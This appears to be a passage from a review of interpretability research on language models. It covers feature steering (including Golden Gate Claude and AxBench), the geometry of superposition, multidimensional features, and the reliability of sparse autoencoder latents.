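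In the paper, clamping the bridge latent at ten times its highest value made Claude say that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Later the same week, Anthropic put a version of Claude with this latent turned up on its website for 24 hours. Users could reach it by clicking a small bridge icon. Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, reports that the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll when asked how to spend $10. When asked for a love story, the model wrote about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

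Anthropic stressed that nobody had told Claude to play a part, either in the conversation or in hidden instructions, and that it had not trained Claude on extra examples. It called the demonstration "a precise, surgical change" to the model's internal activations. The change was precise in that it altered one latent out of millions, but it made Claude mention the bridge in answers to most questions.

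The public reaction was partly amusement. In *Golden Gate Claude*, Willison called the public version "absurdly fun and weird". When asked for names for a pet pelican, the model first suggested "Golden Gate". Willison posted a chocolate recipe with instructions to melt the chocolate in seawater and pour it over the bridge. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, an earlier short blog post named after the paper, Willison (2024) had credited Anthropic with "big advances" in interpretability.

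Researchers began using the bridge as a standard example. The following year, Stanford researchers designed a benchmark for steering and used "Golden Gate Bridge" as the sample concept in their diagram of how it worked.

### AxBench compares latents with prompts

Golden Gate Claude showed that clamping a latent can change a model's behavior, but it did not show that clamping is a good way to do so. A written instruction to mention the bridge in every answer might have worked as well or better. Templeton and colleagues compared their latents with directions calculated from the same few examples they had used to find the latents. These directions mostly failed to steer Claude as intended, but a few examples are very little data for calculating a direction, and the researchers said they had not rigorously compared steering methods.

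Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, made a larger comparison on two of Google's open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each of two layers in each model, they took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope latents. Each method had to make the model bring a concept into its answers to ordinary requests. A language model graded every answer 0, 1 or 2 on three points: whether it included the concept, whether it did what the user asked, and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades:

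score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a grade of 0 on any point makes the whole score 0. An answer that talks beautifully about a bridge and ignores the question therefore scores nothing. Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength for each concept on half of the requests and measured the score on the other half. Average scores over both models were:

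| Method | Score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.894 |
| LoRA (training a small set of added weights) | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained both to detect the concept and to steer) | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder latent | 0.165 |
| Main direction of variation (principal component analysis) | 0.105 |
| Direction from a linear probe | 0.098 |

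The difference in means, about the simplest method possible, averages the activation vectors for texts that contain the concept, subtracts the average for texts that don't, and adds the result to the model's activations. It beat the latents without needing an autoencoder. The methods that learn from labeled examples had 144 examples for each concept, which a language model could write for less than a cent in total.

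The lowest nonzero score an answer can get is 1, when all three grades are 1. An average of 0.165 therefore means that at most about one answer in six included the concept, followed the request and stayed fluent. By similar reasoning, at least 45% of answers did all three with prompting.

The latents still did better than some other directions, including those from probes. Wu and colleagues noted that their results may understate what autoencoders can do. Neuronpedia's automatic labels tend to describe particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts, so some latents may have failed because they were mislabeled. But when the researchers used the labeled examples to pick the latent that best detected each concept, the steering score fell slightly, to 0.157, which suggests that a latent that detects a concept well may be poor at producing it.

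### The 2026 reply

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) took up the problem of labels using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active and checked how well this share predicted the tags. They dropped rare tags, as well as latents that seemed unlikely to affect the output, and kept the 50 best matches from each forum.

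When they clamped these latents in Gemma-2-9B, the scores were far higher than in AxBench. For several forums, the scores were about level with LoRA's, which Wu and colleagues had measured at around 0.6 on this model. Prompting, the simplest baseline, still did better, so the result doesn't overturn the main finding of AxBench, despite the subtitle's claim that sparse autoencoders "*can* outperform simple baselines". Jørgensen and Hansen consider prompting a somewhat unfair competitor, because developers train these models to follow instructions. This is a reasonable defense of using autoencoders to study models, but not of using them to control models.

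The comparison with LoRA is also less reliable than it looks, because Jørgensen and Hansen didn't rerun LoRA with their new labels. They did rerun prompting, and its scores rose too, perhaps because a tag like "baseball" is easier to understand than many automatic labels. LoRA might have improved for the same reason.

The two studies also differ in what they tested. Wu and colleagues started from a list of concepts and measured how well each method could produce them, while Jørgensen and Hansen searched about 131,000 latents per layer for the ones that best matched a tag. The selection itself seems to have mattered, because the chosen latents steered better than random ones even with their old Neuronpedia labels. So the reply shows that some latents steer well, but someone who needs to steer toward a particular concept may not find a latent for it.

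The method also uses labeled text, though sparse autoencoders were attractive partly because they didn't need labels. Anyone with labeled examples could instead use them to calculate a direction or train LoRA. Jørgensen and Hansen repeated the experiment on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with another group's autoencoders, but could not steer it well.

One explanation they suggest for the gap between the studies is that Wu and colleagues used a single strength for all latents. This is probably wrong, because the AxBench paper describes choosing the strength separately for each concept. Their criticism of the automatic grader is stronger. For example, with a latent for Spain clamped, the model wrote a code comment in Spanish, and the grader scored it 0 on whether it included the concept. Errors like this may also have lowered the scores of other methods.

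### What steering shows about a latent

Clamping a latent provides evidence that its top examples can't. Researchers name a latent from the texts on which it is active, then turn it up on texts where it is normally inactive. If the output changes as they would expect from the name, as it did with the bridge, the result supports the name, because the output could have changed in some other way or not at all. It also shows that the latent's direction affects the later layers.

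Steering with the bridge latent doesn't show that the model uses the latent in normal operation, because setting it to ten times its highest natural value puts the model in a state that no text in the sample produced. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage". Steering also doesn't show that the latent is the model's own unit for the concept, since other directions, such as a difference in means, can have similar effects.

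Setting a latent to zero on text where it is already active tests more directly how the model ordinarily uses it. Templeton and colleagues did this with the sentence "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", which Claude correctly completes with "Sacramento". They zeroed each active latent in turn and measured how much less Claude favored Sacramento over Albany, the capital of New York. The five latents with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, roughly the concepts a person would need to work out the answer. When the sentence was instead about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the California and Los Angeles latents had little effect, so they don't matter every time Bryant is mentioned.

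Anyone who looked only at the most active latents would have missed most of this. The Lakers latent was the 70th most active on the sentence, and the California latent was the 97th. Only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest effects. Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked, and on some other prompts they found no interesting intermediate steps. A small effect is also hard to interpret, because the unreconstructed part of the activation vector remains after a latent is removed and may contain information about the same concept.

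## Whether real models arrange features as the toy pictures showed

The toy models of 2022 suggested that a layer of a language model represents more features than it has dimensions, that each feature has one direction, and that the directions spread apart to limit interference. Researchers have since tested all three ideas on real models.

### More features than dimensions

The most direct evidence comes from sparse autoencoders. The main one that Bricken and colleagues studied had eight times as many latents as the layer had neurons, and most of the latents they sampled were interpretable. The layer would have far more features than dimensions if each latent were a feature, but designers choose the number of latents, and an autoencoder can split one feature among several of them.

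Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tried to measure superposition without counting every latent equally. They calculate sᵢ, the share of an autoencoder's total activation that belongs to latent i, and then an effective number of features:

F = e^H, where H = −Σ sᵢ ln sᵢ

H is the entropy, which is higher when the activation is spread more evenly. F is 10 when ten latents have equal shares and close to 1 when one latent has nearly all the activation. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the amount of superposition, and a result above 1 means the layer has more effective features than neurons. In toy models, this measure correlated at 0.94 with the known answer. In Pythia-70M, it peaked in the early neuron layers and then declined.

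The measure still depends on the autoencoder. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two equally active features, so the right answer is one feature per neuron. If the autoencoder splits one feature between two latents, the shares become ½, ¼ and ¼. F rises from 2 to 2.83, and the layer appears to have 1.4 features per neuron.

Bereska and colleagues also used their measure to test whether superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples. If it does, training an image classifier to resist these attacks should reduce superposition. But on simple tasks, in networks with spare capacity, this training increased the number of effective features.

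### Superposition and scaling laws

The loss of language models falls predictably as they get larger. Liu, Liu and Gore argue in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) that superposition is one reason. They trained versions of the 2022 toy model in which some features were much more common than others. To control how many features a network kept, they added a training rule that either shrank its weights or pushed each feature's arrow toward length 1.

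When the rule shrank the weights, networks of width m kept roughly the m most common features, and the loss came from the features they dropped. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, this loss falls as 1/m^(α−1). At α = 1.2, doubling the width removes only 13% of it. When the networks kept all the features in superposition, the loss came from interference. The average squared overlap between many directions in m dimensions is about 1/m, so doubling the width halved the loss for a wide range of feature frequencies.

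The frequency of a token in text is roughly proportional to 1/i, where i is its frequency rank, so a language model that dropped rare tokens should improve very slowly as it gets wider. Liu and colleagues fitted the losses of four open model families, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, on four datasets. The part of the loss that depends on the width m fell as 1/m^0.91. Doubling the width therefore removes about 47% of it, close to the 50% expected from interference.

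This match is encouraging, but the wider models in these families are usually deeper too, so reduced interference may not explain their lower loss. Liu and colleagues expect some of the loss to come from the processing between layers.

They also treat each token as a feature, and take its direction from the model's output weights. These weights contain a vector for each of tens of thousands of tokens, in a space of at most a few thousand dimensions. None of these vectors has length zero, so they conclude that the models use strong superposition. But a model has to be able to output every token, and it outputs only one at a time, so two dimensions are enough. If you place 50,000 vectors of equal length around a circle, each one has the largest dot product with an activation vector pointing the same way. Superposition in the toy models is harder, because the network must read several features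 from the same vector.

The overlaps between token vectors are also weak evidence. Their average square was roughly 1/m, as the theory predicts, but random directions would also give about 1/m. With 50,000 tokens in 768 dimensions, the average would be 0.00128 for perfectly spread directions and 0.00130 for random ones.

A more general argument for superposition is that language models recognize far more people, places and topics than they have dimensions. But this works only if most of these things have their own directions.

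### Days of the week on a circle

The best-known exceptions are concepts that repeat in a cycle. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues searched for features that need more than one dimension. Their definition excludes combinations of simpler features. Latitude and longitude count as two features if they vary independently, and dog breeds count as separate features if each has its own direction and only one is active at a time.

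Engels and colleagues grouped autoencoder latents with similar directions, rebuilt the activation vectors from one group at a time, and plotted the results. In GPT-2, they found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century, all in the correct order. Mistral 7B, a larger open model, had circles for days and months.

The toy models don't explain why the days of the week and the months are arranged in calendar order. A network could fit seven features that never occur together into two dimensions as a heptagon, much like the toy pentagon. But if only the spacing mattered, any order around the heptagon would work equally well. Seven days have 360 possible circular orders and twelve months have about 20 million, so calendar order is very unlikely to be an accident.

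Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by giving Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They moved the representation of "Monday" to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation vector with one from a prompt about the other day.

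GPT-2 had the circles too, but it answered only 8 of 49 such questions about days correctly, so having a circle doesn't mean a model can calculate with it. It is also unclear how common such features are. GPT-2's three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th among 1,000 groups of latents on a score for multidimensional features. Engels and colleagues couldn't tell whether other high-scoring groups were real multidimensional features they had failed to recognize.

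### What the circle is used for

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about months by ordinary addition rather than by moving around a circle of months. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When they copied part of the model's activations from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model often answered "February", and copying from the months question into an addition problem often made it answer 14. They traced much of the addition to 28 neurons in one layer, which work on numbers, months, weekdays and hours alike. A circle for the answer appeared only several layers later.

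The two studies are compatible if the circle tells later layers which month the question mentions but plays no part in the arithmetic.

The space between the days may not mean anything either. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moves the representation slightly toward Sunday, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found similar shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but clock times never moved the representation more than about 6 degrees, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size to those from clock times.

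Gupta and colleagues then moved the representation halfway to the next day in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". This changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A change of the same size in a direction outside the circle's plane shifted the prediction by one to two hours.

They also moved the representation in an early layer around the circle at a steady speed. The model's output barely changed while the representation was near a day and changed quickly between days. When a prompt was ambiguous between two days, the representation moved toward the center of the circle instead of into the gap between them.

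These results make the weekdays look more like the toy models again, with seven separate features sharing two dimensions. The calendar order still needs explaining, however. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that weekdays are especially likely to look discrete because there are only seven.

### Counting characters along a curve

A quantity with many closely spaced values is a better test. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text. The model receives only tokens, so it has to track how many characters are already on the line.

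Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among them. Using a variant of a sparse autoencoder, they found ten latents that together covered the curve. Each latent responded to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and at most counts two were active. You can therefore describe the representation as either ten features or one curved feature.

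A linear probe alone would not have revealed the curve. It predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, which looks like good evidence for a single direction.

A single direction would work badly here because, if neighboring counts are a fixed distance apart, the arrow for 150 must be 150 times as long as the arrow for 1. Giving every count its own dimension would take 150 dimensions. The curve keeps the arrows at similar lengths and uses only six dimensions.

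The curve also lets the model compare two counts by rotating one of them. Claude represents line width on a second curve. An attention head rotates the two curves so that each character count lines up with a slightly larger line width, and it therefore responds strongly when the line is almost full.

Interventions confirmed that the model uses the curve. Removing the six dimensions had a large effect on predictions only where the next token was a line break. In one prompt, the text was 42 characters into a 50-character line and the next word was "aluminum". Replacing the average vector for 42 with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line.

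Along this curve, the directions for neighboring counts overlap strongly, those for more distant counts overlap negatively, and those for even more distant counts overlap positively again, so the directions are not spread as far apart as possible. Gurnee and colleagues reproduced these ripples in a simulation of 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, in which each point attracted its nearest neighbors and repelled all the others. The 2022 polytopes, by contrast, resembled the result of repulsion alone.

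This is one task in one model, and the researchers could trace the curve only because they knew which quantity to look for.

Features like these also make the number of latents a poor measure of the number of features. Each latent has only one direction, so if only one can be active at a time, reconstructing every point on a circle of radius 1 with an error of at most 0.1 takes 32 latents, and an error of at most 0.01 takes 315. Three latents would be enough if two could be active together, but the sparsity penalty favors adding more. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) identified 77 latents that respond to month names in Mistral 7B. The 12 that contributed most to the representation of months accounted for only 28% of the activation in this set.

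### Related features lie close together

In language models, latents for related concepts tend to have similar directions. Nothing in the main toy models would produce this, because their features were independent. The network that Prieto and colleagues trained on word records had the same design, but its features were 10,000 common words whose correlations came from Wikipedia text.

To see why correlated features might overlap, suppose "Beatles" and "Lennon" always appear together and share one direction, each with length 0.71. When both words are present, each word's reading is 0.5 from itself plus 0.5 from interference by the other, for a total of 1. Giving each word its own direction of length 1 would take a second dimension and double the sum of the squared weights. But if one word appears alone, both readings are 0.5 instead of 1 and 0, so the benefit of sharing depends on how often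 the words appear together.

Similarly, the trained network reconstructed "Beatles" better in context than by itself in 81% of the passages that contained the word. The words formed clusters, such as names and sports terms, when the network had 200 dimensions. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but they came back when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, a penalty on large weights often used in training language models. Weight decay had made Liu and colleagues' networks drop rare features, but the features in those networks were independent.

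The months formed a circle in calendar order because January appears more often with February and December than with August. A linear readout recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, even though their directions overlapped.

The arrangement also depends on how many dimensions the network has. Prieto and colleagues created 12 artificial features whose correlations followed a cycle. The network placed them in a circle when it had fewer than 6 dimensions, in opposite pairs when it had 6 to 10, and at right angles when it had 12. The opposite pairs shown in 2022 are therefore one of several possible arrangements.

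Correlations between features also make their arrangement more predictable. In *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), researchers trained ten small networks from different random starts on each kind of data, then checked whether the same pairs of features overlapped. With 90 features in 30 dimensions, the networks' overlaps had an average correlation of 0.80 when all the features were correlated, but only 0.17 when the features were independent. Which independent features overlap is therefore largely accidental.

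But correlations don't explain every shape. Prieto and colleagues also trained a network to predict the direction from one US city to another. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no cities were correlated, but the network still learned their coordinates. Keeping only those coordinates reduced its accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing them reduced it to 22%. A circle or map in a language model could therefore come from words that appear together or from a quantity the model needs for a calculation, and you can't tell which from a plot alone.

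### Two conceptual critiques

*SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, a post from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, uses a thought experiment in which you have a complete list of a model's features and a perfect description of each. If superposition fully explained the model's activation space, you could build an equally useful one by giving the features almost any set of nearly perpendicular directions, perhaps adjusted for correlations. The post argues that the new space would be less useful to the model, because the features' original positions also contain information. Its main example is the order of the weekdays.

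On this view, researchers might have to explain each pattern separately, add a theory of geometry to superposition, or replace superposition altogether. For example, if distance in a space reflects meaning, sentences about blue boats will be near sentences about other boats and other blue things. A sparse autoencoder could then find directions for "blue" and "boat" even if the model doesn't use either as a unit.

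Prieto and colleagues answer part of this critique by showing that correlations can produce clusters and circles in a network that uses superposition. The post allows for correlations, but its author isn't sure that a huge table of them would count as understanding. The weekday example looks weaker now that Feucht and colleagues have found no role for the circle in the arithmetic. The character counts are a stronger example, because Claude uses the relative positions of points on its two curves.

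Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, who posts as lsgos, made a different criticism in August 2024. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* separates the claim that models represent features as directions from the claim that each feature has a single, understandable meaning. In a comment on the post, Smith calls these claims logically independent. A model could represent only concepts people understand but in a format more complicated than directions, or it could have directions that add up neatly but mean nothing to us. A list of a model's latents could show that nothing dangerous was missing only if both claims held throughout the model.

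One reply is that the superposition hypothesis needs only some features to be linear. A network can have thousands of overlapping, readable directions and also a few circles. Engels and colleagues kept the hypothesis but replaced single directions with small subspaces nearly at right angles to one another. They also agree that their circles are linear in that each lies in a flat plane. Chris Olah discussed the terminology in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). As *one dimensional vs multi dimensional features* explains, Olah uses "one-dimensional" to describe the structure of a feature, not the width of the activation vector.

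Anthropic's researchers had also considered some of these complications early on. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues ran side experiments with correlated features, though the correlations were simpler than those in real text. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues speculated about curved families of features.

The hypothesis in this reply is weaker than the one that made sparse autoencoders attractive. If some features are directions and others are curves, a list of directions may still be useful, but it doesn't fully describe what the model represents.

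### Toy predictions and real models

| Toy prediction | Finding in real models | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A layer represents more features than it has dimensions | Autoencoders find more interpretable latents than neurons, but can split one feature into many latents | Likely, but not proved |
| Each feature has one direction | Many concepts seem to, but character counts follow a curve in six dimensions | True of some features |
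| Directions spread as far apart as possible | Related concepts have similar directions, sometimes in a meaningful order | False for related features |
| Features form small, separate shapes such as pairs and pentagons | Researchers have mostly found clusters, circles and rippled curves | Little support |
| Interference raises the loss of narrow models | The part of the loss that depends on width falls roughly as 1/m | Consistent, but depth may also explain it |

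## Whether sparse autoencoders recover one true set of features

In a toy model, researchers know which features a sparse autoencoder should find. Many hoped that a language model also had a definite list of features and that a large enough autoencoder would find it. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls such a list *canonical* if it is unique (no other list is equally good), complete, and atomic (no feature in it breaks down into simpler ones).

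### Splitting and absorption

As autoencoders get larger, a broad latent often splits into several narrower ones. This *feature splitting* can be harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a Gemma Scope autoencoder with one latent for tokens beginning with a lowercase "l" and another for those beginning with an uppercase "L". Someone who finds both latents can still detect the letter in either case.

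Chanin and colleagues also found a more damaging kind of splitting, which they call *feature absorption*. In another autoencoder for the same model, latent 6510 responds to most tokens that begin with S, but it is zero on the token "short", even though a linear probe classifies this token correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", is active instead. Its cosine similarity with the probe's direction is 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it is about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 is on the tokens it responds to, so it contributes a similar amount along the probe's "starts with S" direction.

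Setting latent 1085 to zero made the model much worse at naming the first letter of "short". If the researchers removed the probe's direction from the latent beforehand, setting it to zero no longer had a significant effect. A latent that seems to be about one word therefore also carried information about that word's first letter.

The sparsity penalty rewards this arrangement. Suppose "starts with S" has the direction s and "short" has the direction t, both of length 1 and at right angles. The token "short" produces the vector s + t, and other S words produce s. An autoencoder with two latents can rebuild both vectors exactly in two ways:

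| Dictionary | Latent directions | Values on other S words | Values on "short" | Penalty on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | s and t | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| Absorbed | s and (s + t)/√2 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41 |

In the absorbed version, the encoder computes the first latent with the weights s − t. These weights have a dot product of 1 with s but 0 with s + t, so the latent for S words turns off on "short". If "short" makes up 5% of inputs and other S words 20%, the average penalty falls from 0.30 to 0.27, with no loss of accuracy. A TopK autoencoder has no penalty to reduce, but absorption still frees one of its limited number of active latents.

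Absorption works because "short" never appears without its first letter. If t could occur alone, the second latent would wrongly add s. Absorption also requires no spare latents, unlike the "red square" latent that combines two independent features. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features and four latents. The autoencoder recovered all four features when they were independent, but learned the absorbed version when one feature was active only when another was.

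They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser autoencoders. They tested only first letters, but many other concepts have the same structure. For example, every algebra text is also a mathematics text. Their measure is conservative because it counts only cases in which the main latents are completely inactive and a single other latent clearly takes over.

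The gaps are hard to notice because a latent's top examples all fit its label. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a latent to detect deception, since it could fail to activate on a kind of deception that has its own narrower latent.

### What larger dictionaries add

To test whether autoencoders are complete, Leask and colleagues moved latents between autoencoders of different sizes, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2. When they added latents from an autoencoder with 1,536 latents to one with 768, some raised the reconstruction error by duplicating information. Others lowered it, mostly those with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller autoencoder.

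One of these new latents responds to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller autoencoder had no similar latent. On inputs where this latent was active, the smaller autoencoder's error was 0.59 higher than on other inputs, compared with 0.29 for the larger one. The smaller autoencoder missed some information entirely and described other things too coarsely.

Making the dictionary larger reduces the error, but with diminishing returns. Increasing the number of latents 128-fold, from 768 to 98,304, cut the average squared error by 58%, from 2.72 to 1.14. The last doubling removed only 6%. However, Leask and colleagues trained every autoencoder on the same 300 million tokens, and the largest might have improved with more.

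Researchers call what a sparse autoencoder leaves unexplained "dark matter", as in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). Some of it is probably rare features that a larger autoencoder would find. But Chanin and colleagues credit Engels and co-workers with showing that not all of the error is linearly decomposable, that is, a sum of missing directions. If so, adding latents may never remove the error completely. Curved features could be one source of the nonlinear part.

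Leask and colleagues tested whether latents are atomic by training a second autoencoder on the first one's decoder directions. This *meta-SAE* had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to describe each of the 49,152 latents in the original autoencoder. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into pieces that included scientists, famous people, Germany, and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the pieces, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, while random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

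The pieces also resembled the latents of a small autoencoder trained directly on GPT-2, which suggests that large autoencoders partly recombine what small ones represent separately. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. Related concepts tend to have similar directions in language models, so a model could use a single Einstein feature whose direction lies near those for Germany and science. The decomposition doesn't show whether the model itself uses the single feature or the pieces.

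### Different seeds, different latents

If an autoencoder found a unique list of features, two training runs that differed only in their random starting weights should produce the same latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order. They matched each latent in one with a latent in the other to maximize the average similarity, and counted a pair as shared if the encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

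By this standard, the two autoencoders shared only 42% of their latents. Two autoencoders with about 131,000 latents, trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Even across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Many of the unmatched latents scored poorly when a language model tried to describe them, but some were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. The closest match the procedure could assign it in the other run had a similarity of 0.10. So a latent with a clear description may not appear in another run.

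Agreement between autoencoders also depends on their design. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between autoencoders with ReLUs and a sparsity penalty, and cited earlier studies in which smaller autoencoders of this type shared over 90% of their latents on GPT-2. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it. Comparisons within Gemma Scope can't show whether autoencoders with different seeds learn the same features, because DeepMind started all of them from the same seed.

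Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger scale in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). They trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared in other runs, again requiring a similarity of at least 0.7. Chance can't explain matches this close, because in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, even the nearest of 16,384 random directions to a given latent would typically have a similarity of only about 0.14.

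The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of latents were stable, appearing in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, appearing in at most 5%. The unstable latents were active less often, but even masking four times as many of them to compensate harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than masking stable ones. Their descriptions also tended to be about surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable latents.

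Together, however, the unstable latents occupied a smaller part of the activation space than the stable ones, and it was largely the same part in every run, so they were not just noise. You can describe the same positions on a flat map with axes pointing north and east, or with both axes rotated. Autoencoders may similarly agree on a region of activation space but divide it up differently.

To check that this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues created 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions. They gave 80 of them unrelated directions and placed the other 20 in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but latents for the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Crowding features into a small subspace is therefore enough to cause instability, though they acknowledge that this doesn't show every unstable latent in GPT-2 arises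 this way. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) similarly predicts that the starting weights and the form of regularization will generally affect single directions more than the subspaces that contain them.

Even after 10 billion tokens of training, about 8% of latents were still unstable, and that share had leveled off. Autoencoders with ReLUs and a sparsity penalty had almost no unstable latents, but they explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK autoencoders with about the same number of active latents.

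### Autoencoders trained on random networks

Even a reproducible latent may reflect the input text rather than anything the model has learned. To separate the two, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models after replacing the models' weights with random numbers. The experiment extends the shuffled-weights control of Bricken and colleagues from a one-layer model to models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

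A language model described 100 latents from each autoencoder. It then read passages with some tokens marked and used each description to judge whether those tokens had activated the latent. In the largest model, the scores for these judgments overlapped between trained and random weights. Reconstruction scores were often similar too.

Heap and colleagues also ran the trained model with a new random vector in place of each token's usual one, every time the token appeared. The scores fell almost to chance. A latent can therefore be easy to describe in a random network because each token always enters the network as the same vector. If an activation vector is a sparse sum of directions, multiplying it by any matrix W keeps it a sparse sum:

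W(a₁d₁ + a₂d₂) = a₁(Wd₁) + a₂(Wd₂)

The strengths a₁ and a₂ stay the same, and only the directions d₁ and d₂ change. A random layer also contains nonlinear steps, but in small experiments these seemed to preserve or even increase the input's sparse structure.

The control shows that a high average description score doesn't prove an autoencoder has found learned computation. It doesn't show that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones, a reading Heap and colleagues explicitly reject. In their data, latents from random networks usually responded to one or a few particular tokens in every layer, while latents from the trained model responded to a wider variety of tokens in later layers. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a randomly initialized GPT-2, the large group of stable latents found in the trained model almost disappeared, though many descriptions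 still scored well.

### Random dictionaries and known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and randomized parts of the autoencoder. They used Gemma-2-2B and 73,728 latents, and compared fully trained autoencoders with three restricted versions:

- With a frozen decoder, the latents keep their random starting directions, and training can change only when they are active.
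- With a frozen encoder, random weights determine what each latent responds to, and training can change only its threshold and its direction.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.

The soft-frozen version came close to the fully trained one on most tests. It explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85%, and the descriptions of its latents scored 0.88, compared with 0.90. On a test of editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language people speak there, it scored up to 0.78, compared with about 0.73 for the fully trained version.

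This comparison is less damaging than it sounds, because a latent can learn a lot and still have a similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction. If its length is 1, it has a component of 0.8 along that direction and a component of 0.6 at right angles to it. The second component can give the latent a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature, while two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

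The fully frozen versions are a stricter test, and they did worse on some measures. They explained only about 60% of the variance and scored between 0.57 and 0.63 on editing. But when the researchers used the single best latent to detect a concept such as a person's profession, the frozen decoder scored 0.70, the same as full training, and the frozen encoder scored 0.65. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

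These results show that good scores on such tests are not enough to establish that a dictionary's directions are the model's own. They don't show that trained dictionaries are random, since at least half of each restricted autoencoder still learned from the model's activations. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

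They also tested recovery directly, on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, where about 20 features were active at a time. They gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents and the correct level of sparsity. When all features were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents across a batch of inputs instead of on each input, recovered only 3.

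In a more realistic version, the most common features were active on about one input in 16 and the rarest on about one in 300,000. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three designs recovered 7 to 9%, mostly the common ones. All four explained about 71% of the variance, so you could not tell the best design from the worst by this measure.

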